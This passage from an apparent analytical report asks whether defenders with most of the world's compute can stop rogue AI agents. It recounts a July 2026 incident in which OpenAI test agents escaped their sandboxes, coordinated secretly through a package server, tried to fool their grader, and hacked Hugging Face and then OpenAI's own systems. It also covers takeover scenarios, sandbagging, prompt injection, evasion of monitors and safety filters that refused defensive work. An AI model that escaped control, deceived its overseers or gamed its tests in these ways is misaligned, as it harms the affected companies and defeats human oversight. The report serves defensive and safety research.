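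Fixing the flaws that agents use would help less in the first few days. If half the remaining vulnerable machines received a fix every 11 days, roughly the pace after Code Red, a little over a quarter of the original total would have it by the fifth day.

### Detection, attribution, decision and action

Detection often takes weeks. In the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers.

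In the growth example, fourteen days allows 28 doublings, far more than the agents would need to take every available chip. But the median mostly reflects intruders who were trying to hide. An attack that takes over thousands of chips a day would attract attention much sooner, as Slammer did.

Criminals have also become much faster at using the access they gain. Some groups specialize in breaking in and pass the access to another group, which may install ransomware. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group often installs the second group's tools as it breaks in. Mandiant therefore advises defenders to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent.

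There are no comparable medians for attribution, which can take far longer than detection. Slammer was widely known within hours, but investigators still had not identified its author when Moore and his co-authors published their analysis that summer. Decision times also vary too much for a useful average. An administrator can block a port in minutes, while a government may need days to agree on a response to another state.

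Defenders are also slow to act, and this delay is easier to measure. In 2025, the more than 13,000 organizations Verizon studied fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting, down from 38% in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. Poireault (2026) reports a longer median of 87 days in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*. If owners fixed half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 43 days, they would have fixed only about 8% by the fifth day of the growth example.

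Attackers move much sooner than defenders. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of vulnerability exploitation begins within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). Mandiant estimates that exploitation starts an average of seven days before the patch comes out.

Some of these figures exaggerate how often attackers strike first. The research company VulnCheck found that almost 30% of newly exploited flaws were attacked on or before the day they received a public catalog number. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* reports VulnCheck's caution that some of those flaws had already appeared in public advisories. Data from the Zero Day Clock, a project described by Tom's Hardware, show almost no flaws lasting more than a few weeks before someone exploits them, but the project counts only flaws with publicly known exploits. Its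 recent results also skew toward fast exploitation, because a flaw that attackers first exploit next year is not in the data yet.

AI can shorten the time further by finding a flaw from a hint. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose agents found a flaw from only a rough description, before its patch was public. Open-source maintainers often discuss a flaw privately while they prepare a fix, and a rumor from that discussion may now be enough for an attacker to find the flaw.

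Governments have started to demand faster repairs. In June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) ordered federal agencies to prioritize the riskiest flaws. Some must be fixed within three days, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. Agencies have 180 days, until December 7, to adopt the new rules. The deadline is more realistic because it covers few flaws. At one agency that CISA studied, only 1% needed a fix within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next system update. But the order doesn't bind private companies. Even if defenders responded within three days, the agents in the growth example would reach 0.64%, close to the 1% at which they would match the defenders.

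Agencies must also check some systems for intruders before patching them. CISA warned that a patch "generally does not evict a threat actor." An owner who patches on the third day may leave in place an agent that arrived on the first day.

### Choosing a response before knowing the attacker

Starting in spring 2025, RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times to test how officials might handle attribution and decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Each two-hour run was designed for 10 to 16 people, who played senior members of the US National Security Council. The players included current and former officials as well as researchers.

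In the first round, a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were reported around the world. Players did not know who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through digital systems worldwide, and were taking over factories. Nobody knew the agents' goals.

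The first-round players wanted very different responses depending on who they thought had attacked. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agents spread further. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking it for close cooperation, so a wrong guess could do more harm than a delay.

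Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. If leaders approve such steps in advance, defenders can take them as soon as they detect an attack, without waiting for attribution.

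The exercise can't show how long a real government would take, because RAND chose the one-week gap and supplied the answer in the second round. But with a doubling time of 12 hours, agents that began with 0.01% of compute would hold more than half of it after a week if nothing slowed them. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread as far as they had in the second round. They put more hope in advance preparations, including backup systems, secure communications and a back channel to China.

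### Preparing in secret

In 2025, forum writers who examined offense and defense in a world with many AIs described two ways an AI might try to take over. In the first, a "blitz," the AI escapes from its developer during or soon after training and quickly attacks whatever infrastructure is vulnerable. It may be better than any human at hacking but only about as good as humans at long-term planning. It might attack against poor odds because it expects its developer to replace it within months, or because it overestimates its chances. In the second, companies and governments come to depend on the AI while it hides its goals, gains control of resources, and waits to attack until it expects to win.

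The growth example describes a blitz, in which most of the agents' growth happens after the attack becomes visible, so a fast response can prevent most of it. In the slow scenario, the agents grow before the attack becomes visible, so even a response within minutes may be too late. Agents that double only once a month would go from 0.01% to 10% in ten months if nobody noticed.

Staniford and his co-authors also described a slower worm, which infects a computer only when the computer's user happens to contact an infected machine, so it produces almost no unusual traffic. They argued that such a worm could take over more than 10 million machines by moving through file-sharing networks.

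Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, is the best-known recent case of slow preparation. According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), the group first gained access to infrastructure in Guam and the mainland United States in mid-2021. Microsoft and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance exposed it in May 2023, almost two years later. Its targets included communications, utilities, transportation and government. Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

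Volt Typhoon continued its campaign after it was exposed. US authorities obtained a court order to remove one of its botnets, but researchers reported in October 2026 that the group had built another network. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a three-year operation against government, defense and infrastructure networks. DiMolfetta's sources said the operation had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. The new network is hard to track because it constantly changes the hijacked devices it uses. The group has used it to enter hundreds of infrastructure networks, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026).

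Volt Typhoon has people, money and government backing, so a rogue agent might not stay hidden for as long. But the case shows that defenders with far more compute can miss an intruder for years. An intruder that is only waiting needs hardly any compute to keep its access and gives monitoring systems little to detect.

### How much defenders can recover

Supporters of the compute-majority argument can reply that an attacker can surprise defenders only once. A zero-day that agents use on thousands of machines soon becomes public, and defenders everywhere can start fixing it. This limits an attacker who has only one good flaw, but an attacker with several can use them one after another. In the growth example, one flaw that gives the agents two days of growth takes them to 0.16%. A second flaw with the same effect takes them to about 2.5%, unless defenders remove the agents in between.

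Defenders can also increase their own effort after the initial attack. Large AI developers might free roughly 3 million chips by pausing research. That would be about 60 times the agents' total on the second day but would only match it on the fifth, so developers gain much more by agreeing in advance when to pause than by deciding during the attack.

Backups can undo much of the damage. In Verizon's data, 69% of ransomware victims said they had not paid, which suggests that many organizations can recover without the attacker's help, although some may have accepted the loss. Attackers have responded by targeting backups. Mandiant found that ransomware groups in 2025 deliberately attacked backup systems and deleted copies from cloud storage. It recommends keeping backups separate from an organization's main login system, in storage that nobody can alter.

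Restoring even an intact backup may restore the intruder's access. If a company keeps full system copies for 90 days and an intruder arrived 122 days ago, the median in espionage cases, every copy dates from after the break-in. Mandiant found that BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers continuing access to network equipment, had gone unnoticed for nearly 400 days in some cases and routinely survived standard cleanup. Companies that delete their logs after 90 days can't tell when such an intruder arrived or which backup is safe. Restoring a backup also can't make stolen data secret again or reverse physical harm.

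Defenders can slow the attack by slowing their own systems. The Slammer worm spread in minutes partly because infected machines could send as many packets as their connections would carry, and Moore and his co-authors recommended limits that stop a few machines from monopolizing a network. Broader limits can also disrupt legitimate services. Sites could block Slammer safely because it used a port that few important services needed. If it had used the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm did. Shutting down whole data centers in an emergency involves the same tradeoff on a larger scale.

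Limits that always apply avoid part of this problem because they work even before anyone detects an attack. If cloud companies let each new customer rent only eight chips in the first week, agents would need 6,000 new accounts to get 48,000 chips within two days. Honest new customers would have to wait too, but most can plan a week ahead.

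## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face as a test

The growth example uses an invented doubling time, and AISI's simulated networks had no defenders who responded. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, and Hugging Face's security team did respond. Both companies published accounts of the incident, as did investigators from METR, which evaluates the dangers of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

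### How the agents left their sandboxes

The attack arose from OpenAI's testing of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known vulnerability in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the METR and Redwood report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

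Some ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent. Agents that could not solve a task kept working and looked for ways to cheat.

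Each agent worked in a sandbox with no internet access and no approved way to contact the others. But they all installed software from the same internal package server, and they learned to leave notes for one another there. They also found previously unknown flaws in the server that let them reach the internet.

OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. It later found that the first notes had appeared in May, during training. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 4, the agents' traffic crashed the package server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and resumed testing on July 7. By the next day, agents had found new ways to leave messages and to get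 out.

In the new message board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had also worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They held off submitting it because they had read the benchmark's paper and expected a grader to check how they had obtained it. They tried to learn how the grader worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's grader did not check how they had obtained the flag, so the attack that followed could not have improved their scores.

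### From one dataset to several clusters

The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier ExploitGym runs. On July 9, they took over an unprotected application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and used it as an outside base. On July 10, they found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed publicly.

Early on Saturday, July 11, one agent uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to return secret files. It shared the method, another agent confirmed that it worked, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on a production server. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access in several clusters, or groups of linked machines.

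About 700 agents took part. A few coordinated the others, assigning work and telling them when to wait, but some agents ignored requests to pause. One agent accidentally impersonated another, after which at least 19 agents posted keys for signing their messages.

At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them but don't know which one. Other agents carried on until July 13, when Hugging Face cut off their access.

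By then, the agents had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they had opened was five datasets related to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, according to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face used AI both to detect the intrusion and to investigate it. A language model sorts the company's security alerts to separate likely intrusions from everyday noise, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this triage with flagging the attack. Analysis agents then went through a log of more than 17,000 attacker events. They rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. This took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally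 have expected.

The alarm came late, however. Several security tools produced signals during the attack, but Hugging Face had not connected them or raised their priority, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The attack peaked over a weekend, and Hugging Face seems to have recognized it on Monday, July 13. It locked the agents out that same day, so people apparently acted quickly once they knew. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

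The agents had also made their traffic hard to read by encoding commands and stolen data and passing them through ordinary public websites. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the defenders found after reproducing the encoding.

A modest amount of compute could have kept up with the attack as it happened, if Hugging Face had applied it to the right logs. The attack's recorded actions, about 17,600 over 108 hours, averaged 163 an hour, and 320 an hour on the busiest day. If a model needed 5,000 tokens to examine each action, the whole log would take 88 million tokens. AISI allowed more than that for a single attempt on its simulated corporate network.

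### When commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with frontier models from commercial providers. This meant sending them real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company.

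Compute does not count toward the defensive share *s* in the inequality *sM* ≥ *eH* if its owner's filters block the defensive work. Anthropic, which is part of the majority, used about 7% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, but Hugging Face could use little of it for the investigation. The refusals affected the investigation but not the alarm, which came from Hugging Face's own triage.

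People disagreed about what should change. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle freely. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own disclosure. It said the incident was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

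Sacks's proposal would also help attackers, who could get a model to decode malware by claiming to be defenders. It would weaken filters that are part of what keeps customers from misusing the majority's compute. Providers can avoid some of this harm by checking defenders' identities in advance, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access program after the attack.

Hugging Face's advice works only if open-weight models are good enough. GLM-5.2 reportedly performed about as well as GPT-5.5, so the defenders had a weaker model than the attackers. GLM-5.2 was still adequate for reading logs, which is easier than finding new flaws.

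### The six premises in practice

The attackers ran on chips belonging to OpenAI, a leading developer. A census would have counted those chips toward the compute majority, since OpenAI owned the models and could monitor them. But the first premise requires compute to run systems that are actually aligned and overseen, and these models were neither. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning and flag misbehavior. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. Even so, oversight seems to have failed mainly because OpenAI had not applied it.

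The second premise, that enough compute goes to defense, looks easier to meet. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of model time to study the agents' messages and transcripts. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys 200,000 chip-hours. Defenders with 1% of 30 million chips could supply that in 40 minutes. More chips would not have fixed the problems at Hugging Face, which lacked permission to use the best models, or at OpenAI, which lacked monitors in the right place.

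OpenAI has not published how much compute the attack used, so the intrusion doesn't provide an exchange ratio for testing the third premise. But it shows two ways attackers can make defense harder. When one agent broke through a defense, it posted the method for all the others. In Lohn's model, layers of defense lose their exponential advantage when attackers share knowledge like this and defenders don't repair what the attackers break. Hugging Face's layers also had a fault in common. According to noze, a setup error had given one shared account far too much power, and the agents became administrators of several clusters at once by stealing its credential. Correcting that setting would have taken almost no compute.

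Timing, the fourth premise, went badly for both companies.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First command on a Hugging Face server to administrator-level access in several clusters | Under 13 hours |
| First command on a Hugging Face server to the agents' last recorded action | About 45 hours |
| The agents' last recorded action to OpenAI's discovery of its role | About 7 days |

If defenders took 45 hours on average to expel an intruder, then by the delay formula an intruder who needed 13 hours would have a 75% chance of finishing (*e*<sup>−13/45</sup>). To reduce that chance to 1%, defenders would have to expel intruders in 2.8 hours on average.

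Hugging Face locked the attacker out before learning whose model was responsible. It still did not know when it announced the attack on July 16, and Delangue believed humans were behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI realized its own agents were responsible on July 20, when it found Hugging Face credentials among their files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of those credentials. That Hugging Face could expel the attacker without identifying it supports the idea from RAND's exercise that leaders should prepare responses that make sense whoever is responsible.

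The fifth premise, that the majority stays trustworthy, fared worst. On July 11, as the attack accelerated, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board joined it. Many first wrote that the attack was unethical or outside their task. Investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered reporting the misconduct to a human, and none of them did. One reasoned that it was not its task to report exposed credentials.

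Some agents that had nearly used up their budgets also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tests, so that other agents could learn about the grader. Karnofsky had worried that AIs might coordinate against people. These agents organized within hours, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part in the attack, but most of those never found the message board. About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, though few of them were active on it as the attack accelerated. One agent that stayed out called the attack "clearly unethical". Even some attackers kept to limits. One of them had found the Hugging Face credentials and built the malicious dataset, but it vetoed another agent's plan to email a dataset's owner from the hijacked application, and the other agent complied.

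The models' behavior also depended heavily on their setting. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ordinary customers could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same benchmark. A census that labels a whole model "aligned" would miss this difference, since GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale to the public while copies of it were attacking Hugging Face.

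The sixth premise, that defenders can remove hostile agents, held up best. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. When agents tried their old keys on July 13, the keys no longer worked, and one agent decided to wait for the service to recover.

Hugging Face's lockout alone did not stop the agents, since they went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems, which set off the July 19 alert. Removal was still easier than it might be elsewhere, because many of the agents had already stopped for some other reason and the rest depended on hardware whose owner, unlike a criminal gang, was willing to switch them off.

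### How far to trust the evidence

Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could study, June 26 to July 13, which excluded both the first message board in May and the later attack on OpenAI itself. It could also remove nonpublic information from their report. The investigators took no payment but accepted free model time. They acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in and that this influenced some drafting decisions, but they said they stood by their conclusions.

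The investigators also relied heavily on AI. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, although copies of that model had joined the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it read, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool results that agents had faked as experiments.

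No agent warned a human, according to this kind of automated search, which may have missed a warning. But OpenAI published several examples of agents that refused to take part, and none of an agent that alerted a person.

The accounts also differ on motive. Hugging Face and OpenAI described an attempt to steal test solutions. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the METR and Redwood analysis classified about 60% as mainly trying to understand the grader and about 30% as mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not check these classifications closely.

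On either account, the agents were trying to get a test score, not lasting control. They often evaded automatic security checks but seldom reasoned about hiding from people. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that they ran destructive commands on the company's cloud systems only as simulations. An attacker intent on harm could have used the 45 hours of access to delete backups or leave hidden ways back in. But few attackers could have launched so many copies of an unreleased frontier model. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how a small group with 160 rented chips would have fared.

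### The dispute over how serious it was

OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented" in its first statement and a "warning shot" in August. Schneier thought people were reacting too mildly. He argued that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis, and asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the US computer-crime law. He compared the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. One of his readers replied that prosecutors could prove intent in the Morris case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness.

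Others were less impressed. Martin Alderson, in the title of a commentary linked by Willison (2026), asked whether this was a runaway agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". He pointed out that Hugging Face is unusually exposed because its business involves running models and code from strangers. Elastic, which sells security software, said its existing detection rules cover the kinds of behavior involved. noze blamed ordinary configuration errors more than novel flaws.

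The marketing theory fits the record poorly. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs afterward. The argument that the methods were familiar is harder to dismiss. The agents found new flaws, but better settings and faster escalation of alerts would probably have stopped much of the attack.

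That is reassuring only for organizations that can make those improvements. SANS, which trains security staff, noted that each early probe fell below the threshold for escalation. It recommended planting fake credentials and decoy systems, which agents have trouble telling from real ones. These measures need little compute, but someone has to install them and respond when an agent uses one. Hugging Face had AI engineers, its own hardware and a model it could switch to when the commercial ones refused, but few hospitals or water companies have any of these.

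## Insider access and shared faults among the defending systems

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the majority's own chips. Even a very large majority of compute may contain only a handful of independent defenders, because each developer runs a few models on most of its chips and every copy of a model has the same faults. Buying more chips to run more copies doesn't increase the number of independent defenders.

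### When the largest developer's model turns hostile

Suppose three developers run all the defending compute, with 40%, 35% and 25% of it. If the largest developer's model turns hostile, the attackers go from having no compute to having 40% of it, which leaves the defenders with 60%.

The two remaining developers still have 1.5 times as much compute as the hostile model, 60 units to 40. But if they use only 1% of it for security, they have 0.6 units for defense. To match 40 units at an exchange ratio of 1, they would have to devote two thirds of their compute to defense. The hostile model probably couldn't use all 40 units for long, since customers would notice that their work had stopped. If it could divert only 1% of its compute without anyone noticing, it would have 0.4 units against the defenders' 0.6.

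The attackers also start inside trusted networks. A defending agent needs credentials to do its job, and these take it past many barriers that an outsider faces. In Lohn's example, 25 weak defenses withstand 1.5 million attempts. An agent that starts past 15 of them faces only the other ten, which withstand five attempts.

The developer can switch its model off, which leaves 60 units against none. Switching off a research prototype is much easier than switching off a model that hospitals and software companies use every day.

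If their models fail independently, dividing compute among several developers makes it more likely that at least one model turns hostile, but much less likely that the defenders lose their majority. Suppose each of the three models has a 5% chance of turning hostile in a given year. If they fail independently, there is a 14% chance that at least one does, and only a 0.7% chance that two or more do, in which case the defenders would lose their majority. If the models share a fault and always fail together, both chances are 5%.

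### How defending compute changes sides or stops working

Karnofsky worried about insider access through a misaligned model, and OpenAI's agents took this route in July 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had concluded in May 2026 that AI agents inside leading developers could plausibly start small unauthorized deployments but could not make them very hard to remove.

A model can also do less than it is capable of. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If a model did the same in security work, its chips would still count toward the defenders' share of compute. If it reported only half the flaws it found in a program, running more copies would not reveal the other half, and an attacker could still find and use them.

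A malicious employee can misuse access that the company granted deliberately. North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities are one example, and in Mandiant's cases some went unnoticed for months. With that much time, an employee who had access to a defending model's instructions could weaken every copy of the model with one change.

Tampered training data would also affect every copy. The July record includes an accidental case of faulty training. According to OpenAI, the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack trained during the weeks when agents had an unauthorized message board and a route to the internet. Its training also rewarded some cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and earned a high reward. An attacker who could alter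 training tasks might deliberately teach a model similar behavior.

Attackers can also hide instructions in material that an agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. In January 2026, the security company Prompt Armor demonstrated it by making Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, upload a user's files to an attacker's account (Willison 2026). A filter limited where the agent could send data, but the upload went to an approved address. Defending agents are especially exposed because their work involves constantly reading suspicious emails, logs and code, much of it written by attackers.

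Agents can mislead one another in the same way. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent recognized that running its code there would be unauthorized, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, with a six-minute deadline.

The remaining route is a stolen credential, and the best-documented case comes from OpenAI's own network.

### July 19 at OpenAI

After Hugging Face locked them out on July 13, OpenAI's agents turned back to their developer's internal systems. OpenAI reported in August that the agents had administrator access to a research cluster by July 19.

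OpenAI describes two test runs that day. In one, agents noticed that the machine running their sandbox had a recently disclosed Linux flaw. They adapted a public exploit, took full control of the machine and moved on to connected systems. OpenAI had some of the world's best tools for finding flaws, but it had not yet patched this known one.

The agents in the other run used a different research model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra. They found a signing key and forging tools that earlier agents had left in a shared cache, and used them to create new administrator credentials for OpenAI's package server. They could make another credential at any time, so they did not need to keep a hidden program running on the server.

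The agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

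The monitoring tool still raised the alarm. Early on July 20, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages. The company reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but six days later it found and stopped another version. OpenAI said the attack had not affected customer data. The review by METR (2026) and Redwood did not cover these events, so the details come from OpenAI.

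Five agents use almost no compute, but these succeeded because they were already inside the network and could build on earlier agents' work. A majority of compute elsewhere would have made little difference unless it was used to monitor those machines. The second run also shows that replacing a misaligned model is not enough if its successor can find the keys the old model left behind.

### Whether different models fail independently

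Defenders could have one developer's model check another's. Suppose each misses 10% of attacks. If *p* is that miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation between the two models' misses, both miss an attack with probability

*p*<sup>2</sup> + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

| Correlation between misses | Attacks that both models miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% |
| 1 | 10% |

With no correlation, the second model catches 90% of what the first one misses. At a correlation of 0.8 it catches only 18%.

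Nobody has published this correlation for frontier models defending a network, but researchers have compared models' errors on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The study suggests that overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures may explain these correlations.

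Those figures probably overstate how much the models share a fault. If two forecasters separately give an event a 20% chance and it happens, both are off by 80 percentage points in the same direction. Surprising events would therefore produce some correlation even between independent forecasters. Some of the answers may also have leaked into the models' training data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that how alike models seem depends on what researchers would expect from independent ones, and on which models and questions they choose.

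*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree with one another more than with the correct answers. The problem was worse among models from the same company, which is a reason to use models from several developers. It was also worse among larger models, so upgrading may make the defending systems somewhat less independent of one another.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and estimated how much structure each pair of models shared by measuring how much better their answers compressed together than apart. They then tested whether models that shared less structure also gave the same wrong answers less often on ten unrelated benchmarks.

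They did, though the average correlation was a modest −0.22 after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning. Groups of five models chosen for diversity and deciding by majority vote gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally able groups, a real gain but far smaller than independence would provide. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning did not reduce shared errors once the structural measure was held fixed, so defenders can't judge independence just by whether two models' answers seem to differ.

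Developers might do better by training for diversity directly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks allow equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, but that standard training often fails to produce them.

These studies measure mistakes, but defenders worry more about misconduct, and the evidence on that comes from a few incidents. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models also escaped internal testing and hacked companies. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* adds that Meta made a similar admission about its own systems. Britain's AISI told OpenAI in August that models from two developers had gone beyond the scope of a cyber test in 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involving the other developer's models.

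Models from different developers can misbehave in similar ways, at least during hacking tests. They wouldn't necessarily turn hostile at the same moment or help one another. The compute-majority argument requires only enough independence for one developer's model to detect and report another's misconduct. But in the July attack, agents running on two different OpenAI models joined the same effort.

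Different models can also depend on the same software. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #192* that security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging system, through flaws in other companies' products. OpenAI also relies mainly on Slack, so one serious flaw in Slack could expose both developers.

### What the safeguards cost in speed

Having a second model check every decision roughly doubles the compute for that work. A 1% defensive share would then do about as much as a 0.5% share without checks. If the second model runs only after the first finishes, its running time also delays each decision.

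Defenders can avoid most of that cost by checking only risky actions. OpenAI offers customers an "auto-review" mode, in which another model examines actions that need extra permissions and either blocks them or asks the user. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attack transcript. But a reviewer from the agent's own developer is more likely to share the agent's blind spots than one from a different developer.

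Limiting permissions reduces the damage from insider access, whether it comes through a misaligned model or a stolen password. Before the attack, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the package server, so agents that were supposed to be isolated could all write to it. Afterward, OpenAI initially blocked all outbound network access from its research sandboxes and removed the package server from them. These steps made attacks harder but also removed tools that legitimate research had used.

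Security agents lose more from tight limits on their access than most other agents do. An agent that can inspect only one department's machines cannot follow an intruder into another department. It has to hand the case to another agent or ask for more access while the intruder keeps moving.

Separating duties means that no agent or employee can complete a dangerous action alone. For example, an agent that writes a security update cannot also approve it, and monitored systems cannot read the monitoring tool's credentials. OpenAI now recommends overlapping, independent controls because agents may attack the controls themselves. However, either party can hold up legitimate work, and their wrong rejections add up, as false alarms do with layered defenses.

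Human approval is the slowest of these safeguards, but the delay matters less if it is short and predictable. The fastest simulated intrusion in AISI's tests needed 5.3 hours. If defenders detect such intrusions after 30 minutes on average and must then wait 15 minutes for permission to act, 1.6 times as many intrusions succeed in the delay model as with no wait. An hour's wait multiplies successful intrusions by about 7, and a two-hour wait by about 55. If permission comes only the next morning, nearly every intrusion succeeds.

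A company that requires human approval needs people on duty at all hours. A 1% defensive share would support 60,000 monitoring agents. If each agent requested one approval a day, and a person needed five minutes to consider it, the reviews would take 5,000 hours a day, which is the work of 625 people on eight-hour shifts. Tired reviewers may also start approving everything, in which case the reviews would still cause delay but no longer provide protection.

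Defenders can avoid most of this by letting agents take limited, reversible steps on their own, such as disconnecting one machine or suspending one account. People would need to approve actions that are hard to undo or affect many systems at once, such as deleting data or changing permissions across a network. A hostile defending agent could still cause outages by disconnecting machines one after another, so there also needs to be a limit on how many reversible steps an agent can take before a person reviews them.

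## Getting separate organizations to defend together

A few companies own most of the compute that could run defensive AI, but the machines that need defending belong to millions of other organizations. Each organization decides what to install, who gets access and when it can switch a system off. A developer with spare chips might find a flaw in a hospital's software overnight, but the hospital could still take two months to fix it.

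### Why defense moves slowly

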